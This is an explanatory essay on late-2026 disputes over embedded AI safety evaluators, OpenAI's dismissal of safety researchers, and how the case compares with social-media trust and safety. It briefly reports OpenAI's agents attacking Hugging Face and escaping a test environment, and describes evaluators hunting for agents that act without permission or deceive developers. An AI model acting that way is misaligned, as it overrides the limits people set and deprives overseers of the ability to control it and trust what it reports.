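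The personal ties are closer than the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving and whom METR thanked in some of its early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR has disclosed in its reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) adds that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. It also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

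METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers the complaint about the investigation, but he was already on the board in November, when METR agreed to do more work at OpenAI. AI companies and safety officials also argue, probably correctly, that the field has always been small and that people who have built these models are the best qualified to test them. Accountants face the same problem and handle it with rules about who may audit whom. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses those that remain.

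If METR's finances did affect its judgment, they could make it either too lenient or too harsh. An evaluator whose donors own Anthropic stock might be lenient with the company. Sacks instead expected evaluators to attack companies in the press. Bass argued that alarm about AI is good for Anthropic, because it advertises how powerful the models are and might lead to regulation that protects established firms. On that theory, both a harsh report and a gentle one would confirm the bias, so it is hard to see what METR could publish to change his mind.

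METR's November report on Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a finding favors the company. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with much uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for most of that acceleration. According to NPR, the finding led to concern in the field and to calls for new regulation, so it doesn't look like a favor to Anthropic. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research has sped up.

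Anthropic had parts of the report redacted and refused to show the full version even to a British parliamentary committee. In a letter to the committee on December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. Outsiders can't check the evidence, so those who trust METR are relying largely on its reputation.

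### The claim about speech

Sacks's history of trust and safety is inaccurate, since the field grew out of efforts to stop spam and fraud long before the 2016 election. He was more accurate about outside groups, whose reports the Election Integrity Partnership did pass to platforms. But the plaintiffs in *Hines v. Stamos* could not connect that work to any restriction on their accounts.

"Unfireable" does not describe the arrangements the companies later made. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and can withdraw it. OpenAI's agreements last for weeks or months, and the company can reject individual evaluators before they start. A law could make evaluators much harder to remove, and Sacks may have had that in mind. The label "EA" is also too broad. METR has roots in that community, but Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture.

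The Foundation for Freedom Online relied heavily on one person, Aviv Ovadya, for its claim about censorship. In 2021 he suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board that the company could delay Trump's posts by seven days, limit how often Trump could post, or have experts review the posts. Another idea, "literacy friction", might require users to watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing a post that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee for a program of ten $100,000 grants on how the public could help set rules for AI. The topics included how a chatbot should discuss public figures.

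Many people would find the quiz patronizing, and it is fair to ask why OpenAI wanted advice from someone who had proposed it. But "lobbied for censorship" leaves out that Ovadya was offering alternatives to restoring Trump's account or banning him. Facebook had already suspended Trump, so some of the suggestions would have let him post more. The report does not link Ovadya to METR or to any plan for embedded evaluators, but it mentions that he was once a fellow at the German Marshall Fund, which created Hamilton 68, the dashboard that Yoel Roth had urged Twitter to expose.

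The report also objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders. Even if that is true, an opinion about immigration has little bearing on whether an AI agent can evade its monitors.

In the assignments they have announced, METR and the other evaluators are looking for agents that act without permission, models that deceive their developers, and tests that fail to catch either. None of the assignments involves a chatbot's political opinions. The vaguest item on their lists is "manipulation", which could mean tricking a user into handing over a password but might someday include persuading a voter. If an evaluator started grading political arguments for manipulation, Sacks's comparison would become much more accurate.

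### Too much power or too little

The lawyer Preston Byrne, who represents clients in disputes with foreign internet regulators, raised an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026) pointed out that Amodei wanted the slowdown to start voluntarily but eventually become law, so that it would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Byrne argued that the comparison with banks therefore fails, because the Constitution protects speech, generally including writing software, but does not protect accounting fraud. He expected new nonprofits to repeat what the old ones had done to social media, this time with access to internal systems.

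Byrne's example was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising-industry group that wrote "brand safety" standards and disbanded in 2024. House Republicans accused it of organizing advertisers to pressure Twitter over its moderation. The group had no government powers, and its influence came from its members' advertising budgets. An embedded evaluator has no comparable budget to withhold, although a damaging report could also drive away a company's customers.

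Byrne's constitutional point applies much more to some tests than to others. A law requiring evaluators to approve a chatbot's answers about abortion would probably be unconstitutional. A law requiring them to check whether agents can break into other companies' computers is easier to defend, since hacking isn't protected speech. Courts have not settled how the First Amendment applies to rules about what a model may explain, such as how to modify a virus. His argument doesn't rule out a company inviting an evaluator in, since a developer also has the right to open its own records.

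Gyges thought the evaluators in the same plan would be far too weak. METR tells reporters it has about 35 employees, only some of whom work on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. Bank supervisors work for the government and can help send bankers to prison, whereas METR's staff can publish a report as long as Anthropic gives them access, which they know it could end. Gyges added that an accountant with METR's social ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He challenged METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, and called Amodei's banking analogy a "malicious lie".

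Amodei seems more likely to have been overselling a first step than lying, since in the same essay he described regulation as the most effective way to slow development. But Gyges is right that the companies have the power. Sacks described evaluators whom a company couldn't control, yet every arrangement announced since then has left the company in control of what evaluators see. The two critics agree that METR is close to the industry but draw opposite conclusions from that, and Gyges's conclusion fits the published terms better.

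The White House wanted companies to police themselves. An official told Curi that AI executives "are not 12-year-olds" and were fully able to slow down their own models. Voluntarily using outside evaluators is arguably a form of self-policing, though some officials thought the existing groups were too close to the companies. Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but competitors are unlikely to welcome that. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Consulting firms also do evaluations, but they depend on their clients for money much more directly than METR does.

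### What happened after September

Trump's tone softened in stages, and he stopped treating the whole subject of AI risk as a hoax. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to a Washington Examiner report that month. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him saying in early November, "I don't mind guardrails", provided the United States did not fall far behind China. Two weeks later, in remarks covered by Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation".

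His administration also backed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), companies that signed the accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Sacks had portrayed such people as a threat less than a month earlier. The pledge did not mention employee-like access, at least as Anthropic and OpenAI have described it, so the White House could support it without endorsing Amodei's plan.

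Anthropic went further, announcing that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Besides Accenture, Anthropic was working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. It also set an independence standard that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess, but this would not obviously cover shares held by an evaluator's donors.

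OpenAI moved more cautiously. In September it published principles for outside assessors that included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, weeks after firing three safety researchers, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
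|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Sets its own priorities within that round |
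| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

This was less than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning that certain models produce before they answer, along with internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. That rule could keep out a known critic as well as someone with a spouse on the board.

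The assessors do not have access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help an outsider find blind spots, and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

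Evaluators would learn the most about whether a company takes its own safety rules seriously by reading its internal chat, but internal chat was also what turned Twitter's staff into public targets. Employees who expect outsiders to read their messages may stop admitting doubts in them. That would be a respectable reason for OpenAI not to have given evaluators access to Slack, though the company has not cited it.

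The publication rules differ among the groups. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's project with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, and explain how redactions weakened its conclusions.

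Transluce also controls its own report, except that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones. The full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes. The public will therefore learn more reliably what Transluce was not allowed to see than what it found.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the investigations valuable. But he argued that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge, because it cited the White House Accord to justify the program and didn't mention the pledge, which was stronger. He was least convinced by Goodfire's role, which looked to him a lot like contract work. Goodfire evidently had other options, since The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5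 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### Bills, subpoenas and lawsuits

Congress could replace these private agreements with a legal duty. In an essay around the start of December, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had made by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only one, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

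Government evaluators would answer the complaint about unaccountable nonprofits, since Congress could question them and cut their budget. They would also strengthen Byrne's objection, because the person reading a developer's files would work for the state. Supporters of the bills will also have to deal with the history. Senator Adam Schiff sponsors another of the three bills, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, and according to Taibbi, Schiff's office once asked Twitter to suspend a journalist. A narrow definition of what evaluators may examine would reassure conservatives more than a promise of neutrality.

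The attacks on evaluators appear to have been only verbal so far. As of early December 2026, no congressional committee was publicly known to have subpoenaed METR, Apollo Research or Transluce over this work, despite Bass's call for an investigation, and no one was publicly known to have sued them over it. In the closest case, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. Its report did not list any evaluator among the defendants.

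There is also no public sign that a donor has dropped an evaluator because of the campaign. METR relies on donations, so the administration cannot cancel its main source of income the way it cancelled science grants for misinformation research. RAND is more exposed because it gets more than half of its money from the federal government, and METR would lose funding if RAND decided that supporting AI evaluators had become too risky.

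## Safety staff cut by their own companies

Trump's allies attacked outside evaluators, but the three safety researchers who lost their jobs around the start of October 2026 were dismissed by their own employer, OpenAI. Technology companies were cutting safety staff long before the White House took an interest in evaluators, and one explanation for those cuts has almost nothing to do with politics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter in which a company hires idealistic people to deal with the harm its products might do, executives lose interest, commercial incentives take over, and the team gradually loses its funding. On this view, political criticism is at most an excuse for cuts that executives already wanted.

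If politics caused the cuts, they should follow subpoenas and hearings, fall mainly on people who worked on elections and misinformation, and spare companies that politicians ignored. If money caused them, they should follow bad financial results, affect recruiters as much as moderators, and also occur at companies that politicians ignored. Internal messages would be better evidence than these patterns, but companies seldom release them.

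### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Musk made the first big cut, a week after he bought Twitter. Other companies followed while House Republicans were preparing their investigation:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 4, 2022 | Twitter lays off about half of its 7,500 employees |
| November 9, 2022 | Meta announces 11,000 layoffs, 13% of its staff |
| December 14, 2022 | Jim Jordan asks five companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, for records of their contacts with the government |
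| January 18, 2023 | Microsoft announces 10,000 layoffs |
| January 20, 2023 | Alphabet announces 12,000 layoffs, 6% of its staff |
| February 15, 2023 | Jordan subpoenas the same five companies |
| March 14, 2023 | Meta announces another 10,000 layoffs |

Twitter and Meta therefore cut staff before Jordan had asked them for anything. Meta announced its first round the morning after the midterm elections, when nobody knew which party would control the House. Google and Microsoft cut staff after his letters but before his subpoenas. Meta's second round came a month after its subpoena, but Zuckerberg had promised investors a "year of efficiency" on February 1, before the subpoena.

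The companies' financial results fit the timing of the cuts better. Meta's revenue fell year over year in the second and third quarters of 2022, its first such declines. Zuckerberg told employees he had hired for a pandemic boom that he wrongly expected to last. Google's advertising revenue fell about 4% in the last quarter of the year. Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, and he had borrowed heavily to buy it.

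Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, accepts that the layoffs followed a crash in technology stocks, but says their timing after more than a decade of political criticism was no coincidence. The criticism may well have made trust and safety staff easier to let go, but the companies had kept hiring through most of it, even though it had been loud since at least 2018.

The layoffs in the table cover whole companies, and figures for trust and safety alone are scarcer. Yoel Roth, who was still at Twitter, said the first round cut about 15% of his organization, compared with half of the company. X later told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety workforce, including contractors, had shrunk by 30% by the end of May 2023. The number of engineers assigned to that work fell from 279 to 55, a drop of 80%. Musk said he had cut the whole company by about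 the same proportion, so trust and safety lost engineers at about the company-wide rate and staff overall at a lower rate. These cuts look more like part of a company-wide reduction than a purge of moderators.

Staff who worked on misinformation fared worse. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that Google's layoffs had left YouTube with one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. CNBC found that Meta's cuts included more than 100 jobs related to trust, integrity and responsibility. In September 2023, Musk confirmed that X had let members of its election integrity team go and accused them of undermining election integrity. He owned the company and publicly gave a political reason, so it takes little inference to see those cuts as political.

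YouTube's cut is harder to interpret, because the company could have chosen the same people just to save money. No American law required their work, and it brought in no revenue. Trust and safety workers told Platformer in 2025 that their jobs had mostly stayed the same, and that new laws had pushed their companies into more work on child safety and age checks. X also dropped the outside vendor it had used to detect child sexual abuse material, and said it would rely on its own technology. Conservatives had not been asking for less detection of this material, so cost or Musk's confidence in his own engineers is a better explanation than politics.

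Of these companies, Microsoft faced the least political attack. Conservatives rarely accused it of censorship, although it did get one of Jordan's subpoenas. In March 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which advised product designers on the risks of AI. The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 left it with seven. In a recording of a meeting about that reorganization, an executive said that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The recording is direct evidence of a commercial motive, and nobody in Congress had been campaigning against the team.

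Even layoffs made for commercial reasons had political consequences. Jackson recalls that in 2020 Zuckerberg told Trump, "I have a staff problem," because Facebook's employees wanted the company to act on one of Trump's posts. Two years later, many of those employees lost their jobs. By the time Meta announced the end of fact-checking in January 2025, fewer people inside the company were in a position to object.

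Executives had also seen X's revenue fall as advertisers left, though some of those advertisers later seemed to be coming back. Trust and safety staff had long argued that their work paid for itself because advertisers would not appear next to extremist posts. X's experience weakened that argument, and Meta's share price reached a record after the company loosened its own rules. Jackson cites a University of Washington study in which one trust and safety worker suspected companies of testing "the boundaries of how little moderation they can do".

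Financial pressure explains the timing and size of the first layoffs at social media companies, but not what happened once profits returned. By 2024 Meta was earning more than it ever had and could easily have afforded to rebuild its misinformation work, but it cut that work further. The political explanation is much stronger for these later cuts.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI originally said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later described a pattern of misconduct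 involving several violations but did not publish the details.

The three researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted an account on X. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason the company gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not.

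Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI answered on October 9 that the dismissals followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

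OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test environment, so it had good reason to guard such details. It may also have privacy reasons for not discussing former employees. But Korbak's job was to give sensitive information to METR, an outside organization, so whether he broke a rule depends on what OpenAI had approved for sharing, which probably only OpenAI and METR know. By Wang's account, her alleged offense had nothing to do with METR. The public evidence doesn't show whether one investigation turned up several unrelated breaches or the company went looking for reasons to remove people it no longer wanted.

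The three researchers wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst did not happen. They also wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were discouraging open disagreement, and that some former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The researchers have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. Still, an employee who saw a security guard walk Korbak out of the building would probably hesitate to answer an evaluator's question.

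Employees in that position have little legal protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California law protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company. He knew of no law covering disclosures to private safety organizations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A researcher warning someone outside the company is therefore legally safer going to a regulator than to METR, even if METR would understand the warning better.

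### Reorganizations at OpenAI and hiring elsewhere

OpenAI had been disbanding safety teams for more than two years. In May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team, which was studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left that it had struggled to get enough computing power, and he accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with a public note reaffirming their commitment to safety. That October, OpenAI disbanded another group, which worked on readiness for human-level AI.

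Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members to other jobs. In July, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The former head of Mission Alignment and the head of ethics also left within weeks of his departure.

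The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), to say that only the team's head had changed. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), separate leaders now handle cyber risks, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and all of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change.

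Spreading the work out this way can improve it, because a specialist who sits with the engineers may catch a problem before the formal assessment. It can also leave nobody with the authority to stop a release. But OpenAI slowed down its next model in August after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the company's "critical" threshold, which suggests that somebody there still had that authority. A reorganization is therefore poor evidence of how seriously a company takes safety, and "dissolved the safety team" can mean anything from mass dismissal to a change in who staff report to.

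Some of the people who left OpenAI continued the same work elsewhere. Anthropic hired Leike within two weeks of his resignation to lead a new alignment team, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in August 2024. That month, researchers on Google DeepMind's main long-term safety team wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. OpenAI also hired its new head of Preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, though he held the post for only about five months. AI companies rarely publish headcounts for safety staff, so it is hard to say whether the number across the industry rose or fell in 2026, and OpenAI's case alone does not show a general decline.

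### Applying the test to AI companies

OpenAI closed the Superalignment and readiness teams while Biden was president and before any federal campaign against AI safety staff, so no such campaign can have been the cause. Falling revenue cannot have been the cause either, because OpenAI was growing quickly. AI developers face commercial pressure from competition, and OpenAI also faces it from a planned public offering. Altman had told employees to give up "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company shut down its video app, Sora. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same week as the safety and ethics leaders, which suggests that the departures were not a purge aimed at safety staff.

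It is harder to tell whether political pressure explains the October dismissals. They came about two weeks after David Sacks warned of "unfireable EA minders", but other officials were pushing OpenAI in the opposite direction. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in a letter of September 9 why the company had released a model it knew was harder to monitor. According to Nolan, the Treasury secretary said OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the attacks, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. When the dismissals became public, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called them outrageous and promised to demand an explanation. A company that only wanted to please officials would have had reason to keep its safety researchers that week.

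The choice of staff is also evidence against a political motive. The three researchers worked on monitoring AI agents and dealing with evaluators, while conservatives had complained mostly about chatbots' political opinions. Sacks did object to evaluators and wanted AI companies to keep them out, but OpenAI signed up four groups of them six weeks later. In another disputed case, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The dispute was over the product or her conduct, depending on whose account is right, and neither account involves a politician.

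Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI also suggests that political attacks don't reliably make companies pull back from safety work. The administration attacked Anthropic far more often than it attacked OpenAI, yet Anthropic gave METR broader access than OpenAI did. However, two companies are a small sample, and Anthropic sells itself partly on its reputation for caution, so it might have lost customers and employees by giving in.

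Some motives can be both political and commercial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what its researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. If he was right, OpenAI was restraining its researchers partly to protect its position with lawmakers, even though no one in government had attacked them. Such a motive would not be detectable from the dates of subpoenas.

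On the available evidence, commercial and managerial reasons explain most of what OpenAI did to its safety teams, and no one has produced evidence that an official asked for the October dismissals. Testing this much further would require internal records. Twitter's staff messages became public because a new owner wanted people to read them. OpenAI's leaders don't want that, but the California subpoena about the company's cybersecurity incidents might turn up messages about METR's investigation of Hugging Face.

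## Where the precedent fits AI developers and where it does not

Musk released Twitter's internal messages before most of the subpoenas and lawsuits over social media trust and safety. Nobody has published the messages of an AI company's safety staff on that scale, but AI developers have already faced some of what came later in the social media case.

| Stage | Social media | AI developers, by early December 2026 | AI counterpart? |
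|---|---|---|---|
| Selective release of documents | Musk gives Twitter's messages to journalists he chose | No comparable release | No |
| A story that joins staff to government | The "censorship industrial complex" | "Trust & Safety 2.0" and the "AI safety blob" | Yes |
| Subpoenas and lawsuits | Jordan subpoenas Stanford, and activists sue its researchers | Officials subpoena developers, but no known subpoena or suit targets an evaluator | Partly |
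| Loss of funders | Stanford's founding grants run out, and the government cancels research grants | No known loss | No |
| Company retreat | Meta ends US fact-checking | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers for disputed reasons, but it and Anthropic let more evaluators in | Not clearly |
| Government penalties | The State Department bars advocates of moderation from the country | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | Yes, against a company |

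The order of events also differed. The State Department acted against advocates of moderation in 2025, years after the Twitter Files, once the critics' allies controlled the executive branch. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic in March 2026, six months before David Sacks compared evaluators to moderators. Critics who already hold executive power can punish a company for disagreeing with them without needing a leak or a lawsuit.

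Legal bills and expiring grants did the most damage to Stanford's researchers, and METR and the other evaluators have so far avoided both. That is only mildly reassuring, because so little time has passed. Stanford gave up its election research about fifteen months after Taibbi and Shellenberger testified to Congress, and by early December only eleven weeks had passed since Sacks made his comparison.

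### Answers that belong to the company

A platform moderates what its users write, whereas a chatbot's answers are the developer's own product. Most moderation disputes began with a user who had lost something, as Jim Hoft lost his Twitter account. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer about immigration hasn't lost anything she wrote, and she can ask a rival's chatbot instead. The developer can also argue that its rules for those answers are its own speech.

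But AI developers lack the platforms' main defense. Facebook could say that a user wrote the post and an outside fact-checker rated it. OpenAI trained its model, wrote the rules and tested the result, so critics can blame it for a slanted answer without proving that a government official was involved. Missouri's attorney general relied on consumer protection law when he threatened four companies over chatbot rankings of presidents, so he did not need to allege government censorship.

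*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approvals. A company that could owe damages for a dangerous model has a financial reason to keep the staff who find the danger, and an equally good reason to avoid any political answer that might bring a lawsuit. Liability for their own products therefore helps the catastrophic-risk testers at these companies and probably makes the work harder for the people who write rules on political answers.

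### Tests for weapons and hacking

A biosecurity tester measures whether a model helps someone carry out a dangerous procedure. This doesn't require an opinion about the 2020 election, and a tester with different politics can repeat the measurement. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was outside the company and could confirm the attack. The Stanford researchers' tickets, by contrast, often depended on judgments about framing.

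Working on threats other than speech gives AI safety teams only limited protection from political attack. During Covid, the argument soon moved from the disease to what people could say about it. CISA's job was to protect elections from hackers, but House Republicans later accused it of policing opinions. An AI developer's rule against helping users modify viruses will sometimes stop a graduate student with a legitimate question, and the company will then have to defend its judgment about what she was allowed to learn.

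Research on loss of control is more exposed to political attack than biological or cyber testing because its evidence takes more interpretation. If a model writes in its private reasoning that it might deceive its developers, researchers can disagree about whether this is a plan or an idle possibility. Critics can also attack the testers' past work instead of disputing the tests. The Foundation for Freedom Online described some AI safety experts as "regulatory migrants" from the field of countering disinformation. Critics could use that label even against someone who now works only on malware.

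Even so, the subject matter of AI safety teams' work is probably their best protection from politicization. Many conservatives defended users' right to question vaccines, but politicians seem unlikely to campaign for letting AI agents break into companies' computers.

### Executives and employees who ask for oversight

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios. Trust and safety staff rarely had such public support from company leaders. Musk published his staff's messages, and Zuckerberg blamed his fact-checkers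 for destroying trust.

Executives can change their minds, however. In a March 2019 Washington Post essay, Zuckerberg asked governments to write rules on harmful content and elections, but less than six years later he ended Meta's US fact-checking. The AI executives' support for regulation also has limits. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that in June 2026 Altman told Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval for models.

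Asking for oversight can strengthen the case against a company. According to Constantin, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. There is some logic in that, since a company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can decline to build it without waiting for Congress. But a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor. That is a good argument for a common rule, but it is also what a company seeking protection from competitors would say. The employees' letter is more persuasive on this point than the executives' essays because its signatories could lose money and interesting work in a slowdown. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, though, so their interests partly overlap with the companies'.

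### Public opinion in both parties

Concern about AI has a kind of support on the right that fact-checking never had. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

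The polls measure worry about AI, not trust in the people who offer to deal with it. A Republican voter may think both that AI is moving too fast and that METR is a left-wing pressure group. People also worry about different things. In exit polls from the November midterms, 57% of voters said AI would do more harm than good, and 76% opposed a data center in their community, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies. Someone who opposes a data center because she is worried about her electricity bill won't necessarily defend an AI evaluator subpoenaed by Congress.

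Broad public concern makes attacking safety work politically riskier. Forlini reports that critics called the administration's campaign against effective altruism a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Trump soon stopped calling the warnings a hoax. Nobody has shown that the polls changed his mind, but he had little to gain by dismissing fears that most of the country shared.

### A government that wants testing

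The Biden administration could complain to Facebook about its moderation, but it had no way to take Facebook offline. The Trump administration has gone much further with AI models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls this licensing in practice.

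The administration has since asked companies for more safety work. Six developers signed the White House accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump said the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the plan as self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls. In October the president's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

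In early December the six companies agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December, officials who had attacked AI safety advocates in September were asking companies to employ safety staff. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had blamed the push for AI safety on a "dystopian" ideology, attended the meeting as a vice chair of the task force.

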